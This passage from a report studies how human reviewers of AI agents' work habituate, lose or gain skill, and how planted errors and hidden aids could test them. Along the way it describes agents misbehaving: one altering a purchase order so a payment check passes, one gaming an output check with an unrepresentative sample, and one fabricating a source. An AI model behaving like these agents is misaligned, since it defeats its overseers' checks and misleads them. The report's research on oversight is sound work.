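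Another measure of quality, how soon code is modified, can depend on how the data are analyzed. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines of code. Devin's code was modified earlier than human code in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis when every line was treated as independent, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for lines from the same project tending to change together. A study that linked reviewers' habits to this measure could reach opposite conclusions depending on which reasonable method it used.

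Merging can't be used as a measure of code quality either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and found no reliable link between a successful merge and good code afterwards.

Logs also miss some reviews. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests and visible human involvement in only 16%, but they point out that a maintainer can inspect a change carefully without leaving a trace. The 400 repeat reviewers are therefore unusually visible. People also don't always look less closely at AI work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code.

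A code reviewer can usually open the lines an agent changed and run them. Someone reading a dashboard summary of an agent's invoices can't check the summary as directly, so habituation could well do more damage there. This is a guess about a different job, and this study can't test it.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Programmers oversee a coding agent differently, by approving its actions one at a time or by stopping it midway. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on people using Claude Code, a coding agent that the company makes and sells. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the agent's stretches of work between user messages) among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced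 users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for when they need to intervene. It suggests they may have "more honed instincts" for when to do so. If so, this would be one of the few signs that people gain oversight skill at work.

The figures fit that account, but they would probably look similar even if users had gained no skill. Someone prompted to approve each action can refuse a bad one. Once they switch the prompts off, they can object during the work only by interrupting, so they interrupt in some cases where they would have refused before. The company also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

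Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they do so to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Many of these interruptions will supply facts the agent couldn't have known, which is useful supervision but not the same as catching a fault.

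The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much each of them changed.

Among the company's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, as judged by the company's model. Yet the company presents more interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Skilled oversight could lead to either more or fewer interruptions, so the interruption rate alone is a poor measure of skill.

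### Why users approve prompts but reject plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, the requests to run a particular command or make a particular change, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. An earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put approval of prompts at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue".

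The company published the 97% figure while announcing that an automatic check would replace most prompts by default. Evidence that people are bad at approving prompts helps the company make the case for this feature. The figure may still be right, but outsiders can't check the records behind it.

Careful users can have a high approval rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts ask to run something dangerous. A user who refuses those 10 and 20 harmless ones approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but will probably catch none of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands, but argues that the high approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex. Its experiment with paid testers, who each encountered a planted dangerous command, is much better evidence about whether users do this than the approval rate is.

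The figure for plans shows that users don't simply approve everything they see. Plans are worth their attention because they are readable, arrive before the work starts and affect everything after it. But users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, and the agent's plans may need correcting far more often than its single commands. Nobody can say that people judge plans better than single commands without knowing how many of the plans were bad.

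Users also decide which prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Such rules remove prompts the user would probably have approved, so the approval rate covers only the remaining prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

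### Mental-health auditors with AI recommendations

A study of auditors at Headway, a US network of mental-health providers, comes closer to dashboard review in one respect, because software gave a recommendation on every item and a person made the decision. The auditors were licensed therapists who checked other therapists' notes on first appointments against 13 criteria, such as whether the note recorded a history of trauma. McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, compared ten auditors before and after the company added a language model's pass-or-fail verdicts and reasons to their screens. The auditors reviewed 9,711 notes before the change and 2,677 after it.

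The average pass rate rose by about 2 percentage points, but individual shifts, apparently for particular auditors on particular criteria, ranged from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 35. The interval for the average (0.3 to 3.2 points) is probably too narrow, because the analysis didn't fully account for all the verdicts coming from the same ten people.

The large shifts in pass rates occurred almost entirely where auditors agreed with the AI at least 90% of the time, and pass rates hardly moved where they agreed less often. This pattern would be expected if the AI was changing auditors' minds on some criteria. For example, an auditor who used to pass 60% of notes on a criterion would end up near 90% if they now accepted nearly every verdict from an AI that passes 90%. An auditor who had always judged as the AI does would also agree with it, but their pass rate would not change.

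It is unclear whether the AI's influence improved the auditors' judgments, because no independent expert had established the right answers. Passes for recording a history of trauma went up, and McLeod and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found mentions that auditors overlooked, since these can be scattered through a note. Passes for an evidence-based treatment plan went down. In both cases the auditors might instead have been deferring to a mistaken AI. Therapists may also have changed how they wrote their notes in the meantime.

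Review time fell 8%, from 8.77 minutes to 8.06. Auditors could have finished far sooner by simply copying the AI's 13 verdicts, so they were presumably still reading much of each note. But an auditor can read the note and still accept the AI's verdict on any point they are unsure about.

The company could learn more with little effort by running the model on the 9,711 earlier notes and checking how often auditors had agreed with its verdicts before they could see them. If agreement on trauma history rose from, say, 70% to 95% once the verdicts were visible, that would measure their influence much more directly, although it still wouldn't show whether the auditors or the model was right.

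McLeod and colleagues, some of whom work for Headway, warn that auditors who keep relying on the AI could lose their independent judgement. Their study couldn't detect such a loss because the auditors never went back to working without the AI. To qualify, Headway's auditors must match expert answers on at least 90% of the criteria in a set of training notes. Repeating this test with new notes and the AI hidden would show whether they can still reach 90%.

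### What the rates can and can't say about skill

Approval, comment and interruption rates are useful for detecting changes. If one reviewer's approvals rise suddenly, or all reviewers start agreeing with the AI on a particular criterion, that is a reason to look at the cases themselves. The rates can't show whether a reviewer's judgement got better or worse, let alone how well they would work without their aids.

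This limits the remedies that Yu and colleagues propose. They recommend a second look at long runs of approvals. That makes sense for code reviewers with a 42% approval rate, who would approve ten in a row by chance about once in 5,000 tries. But it wouldn't work for permission prompts, where someone who approves 97% at random has more than a one in five chance of approving 50 in a row. They also suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too much agent code. Rotation might prevent habituation, but it would also stop reviewers from gaining the experience that could make them good at the job. Their idea of showing reviewers their approval trend next to later defects is better, because it shows them whether they were right.

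An employer can use the same log to estimate how well reviewers tell faulty items from sound ones by having independent experts recheck a random sample. Suppose reviewers approved 420 of 1,000 items and rejected 580. The experts recheck 100 of each and find that 10 of the approved items and 80 of the rejected ones were faulty. Scaled up to the full log, reviewers approved 42 faulty items and rejected 464, a hit rate of 92%. They also rejected 116 of the 494 sound items, a false-alarm rate of 23%, which gives a d′ of about 2.1.

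The experts must not see the original decisions, because those decisions may influence them. When faults are rare among approved items, the sample has to be much larger, since 100 items with a 0.2% fault rate will usually contain no faults. To measure unaided skill this way, the employer would also have to hide any flags or AI verdicts from reviewers for part of the work.

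## Interviews and fieldwork with people who oversee AI

A log can record that a reviewer approved a run in four seconds, but not whether they were bored or had already seen forty runs like it. Researchers have to ask reviewers or work alongside them to find out. Five recent studies did this with developers, scientists, security analysts, graders and everyday users of AI. Most of these people could see more of the AI's work than a typical dashboard shows, so they had more chance to learn from it than many reviewers do. None of the studies tested anyone's unaided skill before and after a period of oversight.

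### Shortcuts in reviewing code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents for work at least once a week, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Much of their oversight took place before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and cut the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it live, probably because many of these pieces took a minute or less. Reviewing the finished code took more effort, and the developers had four shortcuts for it:

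- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

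The first two shortcuts would not have revealed the problem in the invoice case. A plan to match each invoice to its purchase order and then pay it looks sensible. A test that every payment matches its purchase order would have passed because the agent had changed the order.

Developers didn't use the shortcuts on all their work. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, since colleagues might ask him in a meeting how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations. It is reasonable to check more carefully when the stakes are higher, but nobody counted the errors that got through, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the developers had judged the risks correctly.

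### Why people check less

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, described times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. They checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, when the task didn't interest them or after a run of good results. One person examined the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job.

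Some people knew they were doing this, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards, including one person who noticed when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews probably understate how often people fail to notice, because people can't report lapses they never discovered.

People could be busy with an agent without evaluating its work. One interviewee described long exchanges made up mostly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this", which would look like high engagement in an activity record.

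People who oversee AI can also have too little time to check as much as they are able to. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 experienced graders from computer science and psychology. The graders were split into four groups, and each group met twice for two hours. In their first task, they had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers, which left about 15 seconds per answer.

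Most of them started re-marking everything by hand and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they later described as inefficient and frustrating. One said they fell back into old habits because the layout looked like the exams they used to grade. The graders hadn't used AI for grading before, so they hadn't seen a run of good results that could make them relax. Faas and colleagues could have seen whether the habit lasted if they had invited the same graders back after six months of overseeing the system.

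### Knowledge missing from the screen

Reviewers often judge an item by facts that the software doesn't have. The clearest example comes from a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether alerts point to real intrusions. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students worked there as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and built an AI companion that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report on it.

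Experienced analysts could use the companion during the last four months. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets (records of single alerts). Six analysts handled these tickets, but three of them together handled 100.

Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. Most of the disagreement came from 40 alerts that the companion called uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of these as harmless, including 15 from a single rule that flags signs that someone has set up a tunnel from their computer to the internet. The analysts knew that students on this network run their own devices and routinely set up such tunnels, but the companion had no tool for looking that up.

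They had presumably learned this by working through alerts. All of them had been at the centre for at least six months, and student analysts worked 10 to 20 hours a week. But an intruder could also use a tunnel, and an analyst who had stopped looking closely at tunnel alerts would have closed all 15 as harmless too. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the records don't show whether the analysts were applying local knowledge or had become habituated to the alerts.

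A dashboard could show how often past tunnel alerts turned out to be harmless, but that figure would come from the analysts' own verdicts. If they had been closing real intrusions by mistake, those would be counted as harmless, and seeing the figure would encourage them to continue.

In a computational biology laboratory, the missing knowledge was about method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists who test how well coding agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. The main text doesn't give the number of participants or the length of the fieldwork. Passi also worked on the developer study, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. The report covers three kinds of oversight: auditing finished work, monitoring work as it happens and steering the agent beforehand.

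In the auditing example, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer passed the output check because it fell within the permitted margin. When the team went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages those, which preserves the differences between flies. A reviewer who didn't know this could have read the agent's steps and seen nothing wrong.

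To monitor the agent, the lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, used a plot of a walking fly's left and right leg positions. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines didn't do this, something had gone wrong before the agent labelled any steps. Ryo also knew that the plot would miss errors in matching labels to video frames. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks fine.

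This is good evidence of what an expert looks for, but weaker evidence about live monitoring, because the team mostly examined finished runs.

People steering the agent had to decide how much of this knowledge to put in its instructions. With brief instructions, the agent had to work out the method itself, which exposed its wrong assumptions. Detailed instructions risked giving it the solution, and Passi and Singh point out that having to spell out everything defeats the purpose of delegating. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run.

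### Evidence of learning

Ryo's knowledge of flies and the analysts' knowledge of their network are about the work itself, and people can gain such knowledge without ever using an AI system. Overseeing an agent could teach them something different, which is how that agent tends to fail.

Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they had learned from experience where agents go wrong. One learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely to itself, because it would make an important technical decision and then forget it hours later. Another had noticed that agents start doing things nobody asked for after 30 minutes to an hour in the same conversation. A third had a sense of what the agent usually got wrong and what it almost always got right, which helped him decide how much guidance to give. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't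 check whether these beliefs were accurate or had improved with time. A new model might make some of the beliefs obsolete.

The security analysts learned to shape the companion's work by writing their own instructions for the order of the investigation and the layout of the report. With those instructions, the median similarity between its drafts and their final reports was 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The analysts evidently liked these drafts, but the drafts could still have been wrong.

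One analyst also asked the companion where a web address had come from and discovered that the companion had made it up. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it shows vigilance by only one analyst on one ticket.

The best evidence of learning comes from a laboratory experiment that Dissanayake and colleagues ran after their interviews. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python worked with a coding agent on two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an error that made the tests fail, and one with a "silent" defect that passed the tests. In a billing task, for example, the code with the silent defect ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

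After the opening round, participants saw how their solutions had done. The table counts how many silent-defect tasks reached each stage.

| Stage | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
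| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

People checked about as often in both rounds, but more of their checks turned up evidence of the defect in Round 2. They also got better at recognising the defect when they had evidence of it, from 11 of 15 tasks in Round 1 to 19 of 20 in Round 2. The improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant after adjusting for differences between tasks.

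This gain looks like learning from feedback, which most dashboard reviewers don't get, but it could also be suspicion. One participant said that failing a task had made them think there "might be a trap in the questions". If people had only become more suspicious, they should have started "fixing" correct solutions too, but the main results don't include how often they did. Both rounds took place in one session, so the experiment can't show whether the gain lasted.

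Suspicion seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an error that had made the tests fail, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Just six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly treat the result as suggestive.

Participants who rated themselves as advanced in Python fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that knowing the work matters more for catching faults than having used agents a lot. If so, a company can't count on reviewers learning to judge AI's work well just by reviewing it.

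### Evidence of fading

One of Dissanayake's interviewees, a graduate student, said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. This is the most direct claim of deskilling in the five studies, but it is one person's impression.

Developers described being unfamiliar with code that agents had written, which is easy to mistake for lost skill. One wanted to change a font size in such code and spent a long time working out how it was organised. She would have known the code if she had written it herself, so her difficulty doesn't necessarily mean she had become a worse programmer. For a reviewer, unfamiliarity can have much the same effect as lost skill, because faults are harder to see in unfamiliar work.

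At the security centre, use of the companion rose from about 1% of tickets in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. Near the end, one of its heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This clearly shows reliance, but the analyst might have closed tickets just as well without it. The analyst also said the companion took over boring procedural work and left more time for analysis. The logs contain little evidence of this extra analysis. Analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, though they may have investigated further in other tools.

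Four months is also too short to show what seems the most likely effect, that the centre would run out of analysts who had learned the network's usual patterns by working alerts by hand. Banstola and colleagues offered the companion only to analysts whom the centre's managers considered experienced, so that users would be less likely to miss its mistakes. Student analysts stay for one to two years, so if newcomers started with the companion, there might be nobody left with that experience within about two years. Bainbridge described the same problem with the successors of experienced plant operators.

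### What experts want from the work

The graders in the workshops didn't much enjoy overseeing AI. Some felt useless, bored or tired, and one felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group.

When the groups designed their own displays, they wanted to know what their job was, where the AI was strong and weak, how they could make a meaningful contribution, and what their colleagues were seeing. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers, which could be a good way to pass on local knowledge.

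Several of their other ideas might work against lasting skill. Two groups left out the button for accepting each test because it tempted them to grade everything. Groups also wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence, so that they could start where, as one participant put it, "they need me most". Both changes would save time, but graders practise unaided judgement when they mark an answer before comparing it with the AI's mark, and those who see only the doubtful cases get no practice at catching mistakes the AI is confident about.

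The security analysts wanted proof of what the companion had found in other systems. At first it reported its findings as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Analysts became much more willing to use it after the researchers had it attach screenshots of the original pages. The screenshots show that the companion didn't make up a result, but analysts still have to judge whether it looked in the right place, and they may become less able to do so if they no longer do the lookups themselves.

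### Why self-reports can't establish unaided accuracy

People can usually say what they do and why, so interviews are a good source on shortcuts and motives. But it is hard for them to know how many faults they miss. Suppose a reviewer rejects 8 of 20 faulty runs, and an auditor later finds 2 of the 12 the reviewer missed. The reviewer knows of only 10 faulty runs, so they would honestly report catching 80% when they caught 40%.

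In the programming experiment, participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed after they saw their Round 1 results, going from 4.2 in that round to 4.1 in the next.

Even estimates of time are hard to check. One security analyst estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30. With the companion, the analyst's median time per ticket was about 21 minutes, yet they said it saved them 10 minutes per ticket. The saving could be real, because the recorded times included interruptions and the tickets may have been complex, but the records aren't enough to confirm it.

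Interviewees also describe their work with the aid available. An analyst who no longer closes tickets without the companion has no recent experience of working alone, so they can only guess whether they still could. The graduate student's belief that their coding had become rusty is also a guess until someone tests it.

Some self-reports are informative. In the experiment, 16 people fixed one silent defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.9 points higher on a 5-point scale for the defect they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than others. An employer could therefore ask reviewers how thoroughly they checked each item and look for ratings below a person's usual level, but shouldn't use the ratings to identify the best reviewers.

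## Testing reviewers with planted errors and hidden aids

People can't report the faults they miss, and real faults are often too rare to test anyone with. Airports have the same problem, because baggage screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Airports therefore add false threats to the X-ray images of real bags and count how many the screeners find. An employer could similarly plant errors in AI traces, and could hide the dashboard's flags on some traces to measure reviewers' unaided skill.

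### How threat image projection works

Airports call their method threat image projection (TIP). The US aviation regulator was about to introduce it in 2000, hoping to make screeners more diligent and keep a record of their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works today:

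1. A computer selects a small share of passengers' bags, usually between 1% and 4%.
2. It takes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item and merges it into the image of the bag at a random position.
3. The screener presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item.
4. The screen shows immediately whether the computer had added a threat. If it had, the threat disappears and the screener examines the real bag again. If it hadn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
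5. The computer records a hit or a miss. Screeners also find out when they have missed a false threat.

EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum. Some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

The system Buser and colleagues studied had no usable false-alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for good reasons unrelated to the false threats, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system counted only total rejections, without separating these from false alarms. It therefore couldn't measure sensitivity (d′), and a screener could have improved their score just by becoming more suspicious.

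### What airport records show about skill

Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The X-ray machines didn't detect explosives automatically, so the hit rates measured what screeners could find without an aid. On a dashboard, planted errors would measure reviewers' unaided skill only where the flags were hidden.

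The researchers also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught the item in 79% of these tests. Those whose TIP hit rate on the false threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. This is good evidence that planted faults can measure a skill people use on real ones.

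The average TIP hit rate rose over the four years, to around 90%. Screeners may have become more skilled, or the airport may have trained or selected them better. They may also have learned to recognize the images. At the average rate of 345 false threats every six months, a screener would have seen about 2,760 in four years. The airport's two image libraries held about 2,000 images at a time, showing roughly 500 items from four angles each. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, but a long-serving screener would still have seen many of the items several times. Comparing early and late covert tests would help show how much of the rise came from skill.

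Some evidence suggests that practice with particular images teaches people only about those images. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 young adults became better at finding knives in X-rayed luggage, but the improvement didn't carry over when the researchers changed the size of the knives. A company that plants the same edited purchase order every month could train its reviewers to find edited purchase orders and little else. The US patent *Threat image projection system* suggests showing screeners new kinds of contraband as people discover them, and a company could do the same with newly discovered agent errors.

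TIP records can also show short-term lapses. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) cites a study of TIP data in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. An employer therefore shouldn't treat the difference between a reviewer's score early in one shift and their score late in another as a change in skill.

### Plants that look fake

A test with planted errors measures the wrong skill if reviewers can tell which errors were planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some had visible errors, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed things no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

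The images were unrealistic much more often when the computer added the threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%). The researchers recommend using bags more often, but keeping some threats in trays so that screeners don't stop looking there. At airports where the screener can't see the actual luggage, they also suggest inserting whole images of bags that someone has already checked for realism. This method also lets airports measure false alarms by inserting images of harmless bags.

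Planted agent errors could look fake. The supplier might not exist, the timestamps might be too regular, or the trace might be shorter than usual. To avoid this, a company could reuse real past faults, or run the agent in a copy of its order system until it makes a mistake. The company should prepare test items without faults in the same way, because otherwise reviewers could learn that anything that looks like a test contains a fault. To check whether the planted items are realistic, it can tell reviewers afterwards that some items were planted and ask them to guess which. If they do much better than chance, the planted items need to be more realistic.

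Even realistic planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real faults. Screeners did better on the airport's false threats than in its covert tests, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean someone would catch 90% of real threats. In the breast-screening study described earlier, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), the planted cancers were harder to catch than usual. Wolfe told WBUR (2011) that the 30% miss rate in the clinic didn't measure the radiologists' general performance, because the researchers had chosen many difficult cases. But the radiologists' two miss rates could still be compared, since both came from the same cancers. Planted errors are likewise better for comparing two periods or groups than for estimating how many real faults get through.

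### Short bursts of frequent faults

Planting errors makes faults more common, which can itself improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues used this effect. People searched for guns and knives that rarely appeared. In the middle of the task, the researchers inserted a short block in which half the images contained a target. After each answer in that block, the image stayed on screen, with any target circled in red and a message about whether the person had found it.

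These bursts raised false alarms as well as hits. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* attributes this to expectation. People got feedback only while targets were common, so they used that block to judge how common targets were overall. They then needed less evidence to report a target, and they kept this more lenient criterion in the next block of rare targets.

The effect also occurs in people trained for the job. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave airport staff five sets of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, threats were common only in the fourth set. The screeners found threats more reliably in that set, and still did in the fifth, when threats were rare again.

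A company could copy this by starting each shift with twenty old runs, half of them faulty, and showing reviewers the answers. This would cost little and might help for the next few hours. But if it works by changing how often reviewers expect faults, it doesn't make them any better at telling faulty runs from sound ones. The effect carried over from one set of bags to the next, but that doesn't show it would last for months.

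*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested spreading the extra targets through the task instead. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a T among shapes like the letter L, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding fifty displays with feedback raised the hit rate on the ordinary ones, whether the extra displays came in one block or at random intervals. The British security research centre CREST also reports that short bursts of false threats work as well as single ones.

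In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they found more of that letter in the ordinary displays, but no more of the other one. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling whichever letter researchers planted more often. Planting targets seems to direct people's attention to particular things rather than make them more thorough in general. This is worrying for tests of AI oversight, because a reviewer who regularly meets planted payment errors may check payments more carefully and still overlook an agent that reads personnel files.

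Feedback may help people get better at detecting rarer targets. In the last experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets and a second letter made up 20%. Without feedback, detection improved only for the more common letter. With feedback, it improved for both, although the gain for the rarer letter was small and the experiment didn't show that feedback caused the difference.

These results come from very simple displays, and false alarms were so rare that the researchers couldn't calculate d′. Evidence from real screening is mixed. The same paper cites research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP, compared with those that hadn't. CREST cautions that it may not yet be possible to make false threats realistic enough to change screeners' sense of how common threats are. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve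 sensitivity over double screening.

### One dangerous command per session

In an experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic used a planted fault to test people who approve a coding agent's actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different.

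Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The 95% interval is about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain the low rate. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

This looks like habituation, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Testing the same person at the tenth prompt and again at the sixtieth would help, although someone who noticed the first command might be on guard for another. One command per tester is also too few to tell whether a particular person was careful.

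The experiment doesn't show how often testers refused harmless commands, either. Suppose they refused 3% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's real users refuse prompts of all kinds. A 17% hit rate early in the session would then give a d′ of about 0.9. If testers later refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, the same d′ would produce a 5% hit rate. So the whole decline could have come from testers becoming more willing to approve commands, without getting any worse at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones.

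The rate at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%, because the test setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about a destructive command than a developer whose database is at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment while announcing that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts by default, and reported that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. The post gives no examples of the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. An independent team should repeat the experiment. Still, the company's results would have to be very wrong for these testers to count as good reviewers.

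A company would have to test the same reviewers over months to find out how oversight affects their skill, because a decline within one session isn't evidence of deskilling.

### A test for dashboard reviewers

The company in the invoice example could run such a test by combining planted errors with hidden flags:

1. **Baseline.** Before reviewers first use the dashboard, they judge a set of traces with no flags, summaries or advice. The set includes faulty and sound runs.
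2. **Comparison group.** The company randomly assigns half the reviewers to work with the dashboard. The rest review the same kinds of run without its flags and summaries. If that is too slow, they can review fewer runs, but the company then has to allow for the difference in practice.
3. **Hidden aids.** During ordinary work, software hides the aids on a random 10% of the dashboard group's items. The screen has to make this clear, or reviewers may take the missing flag as a sign that the run is sound.
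4. **Planted errors.** Some are familiar, such as an edited purchase order. Others are new, such as one large payment split into two. The company plants them both where the aids are visible and where they are hidden, and makes sure the flags miss some of them.
5. **Sound items.** Independent experts confirm that a set of runs is sound, without seeing the reviewers' decisions. These runs provide the false-alarm rate.
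6. **Delayed retest.** After six months, everyone takes another unaided test with new items. Some reviewers could also spend several weeks on other work before taking it, to show what they retain without practice.

The baseline and the retest have to be equally difficult and contain the same share of faulty runs. One way to match their difficulty is to prepare two sets of items and have half of each group start with one set and half with the other.

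The hidden items measure how reviewers perform during routine work. Reviewers are probably more alert in a formal test, so it comes closer to measuring what they can do.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Unaided d′ falls in the dashboard group but not in the comparison group | The dashboard has weakened reviewers' skill |
| Unaided d′ falls by the same amount in both groups | The retest was harder, or something else affected everyone |
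| The dashboard group gets better at familiar faults but not new ones | Reviewers have learned particular faults |
| Hits and false alarms both rise while d′ stays the same | Reviewers have become more suspicious, not more skilled |
| Scores hold up in the formal retest but fall on hidden items at work | Reviewers still have the skill but pay less attention |

An employer that can't do all of this should at least keep the sound items, the comparison group and the baseline that Anoki's advertisement review lacked.

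### How many planted errors a test needs

Twenty planted errors per reviewer may sound like plenty, but a reviewer who catches 13 of them (65%) could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. These limits come from a standard formula for a 95% interval, called the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed hit rate (0.65), n is the number of faulty items (20) and z is 1.96. In an earlier example, a reviewer's score rose from 8 of 20 to 13 of 20 over a year. Even if their skill hadn't changed, luck would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time.

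A company might want to detect a fall in the unaided hit rate from 60% to 45%, which would be a serious loss. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false positive in either direction. The number of faulty items needed in each period is then

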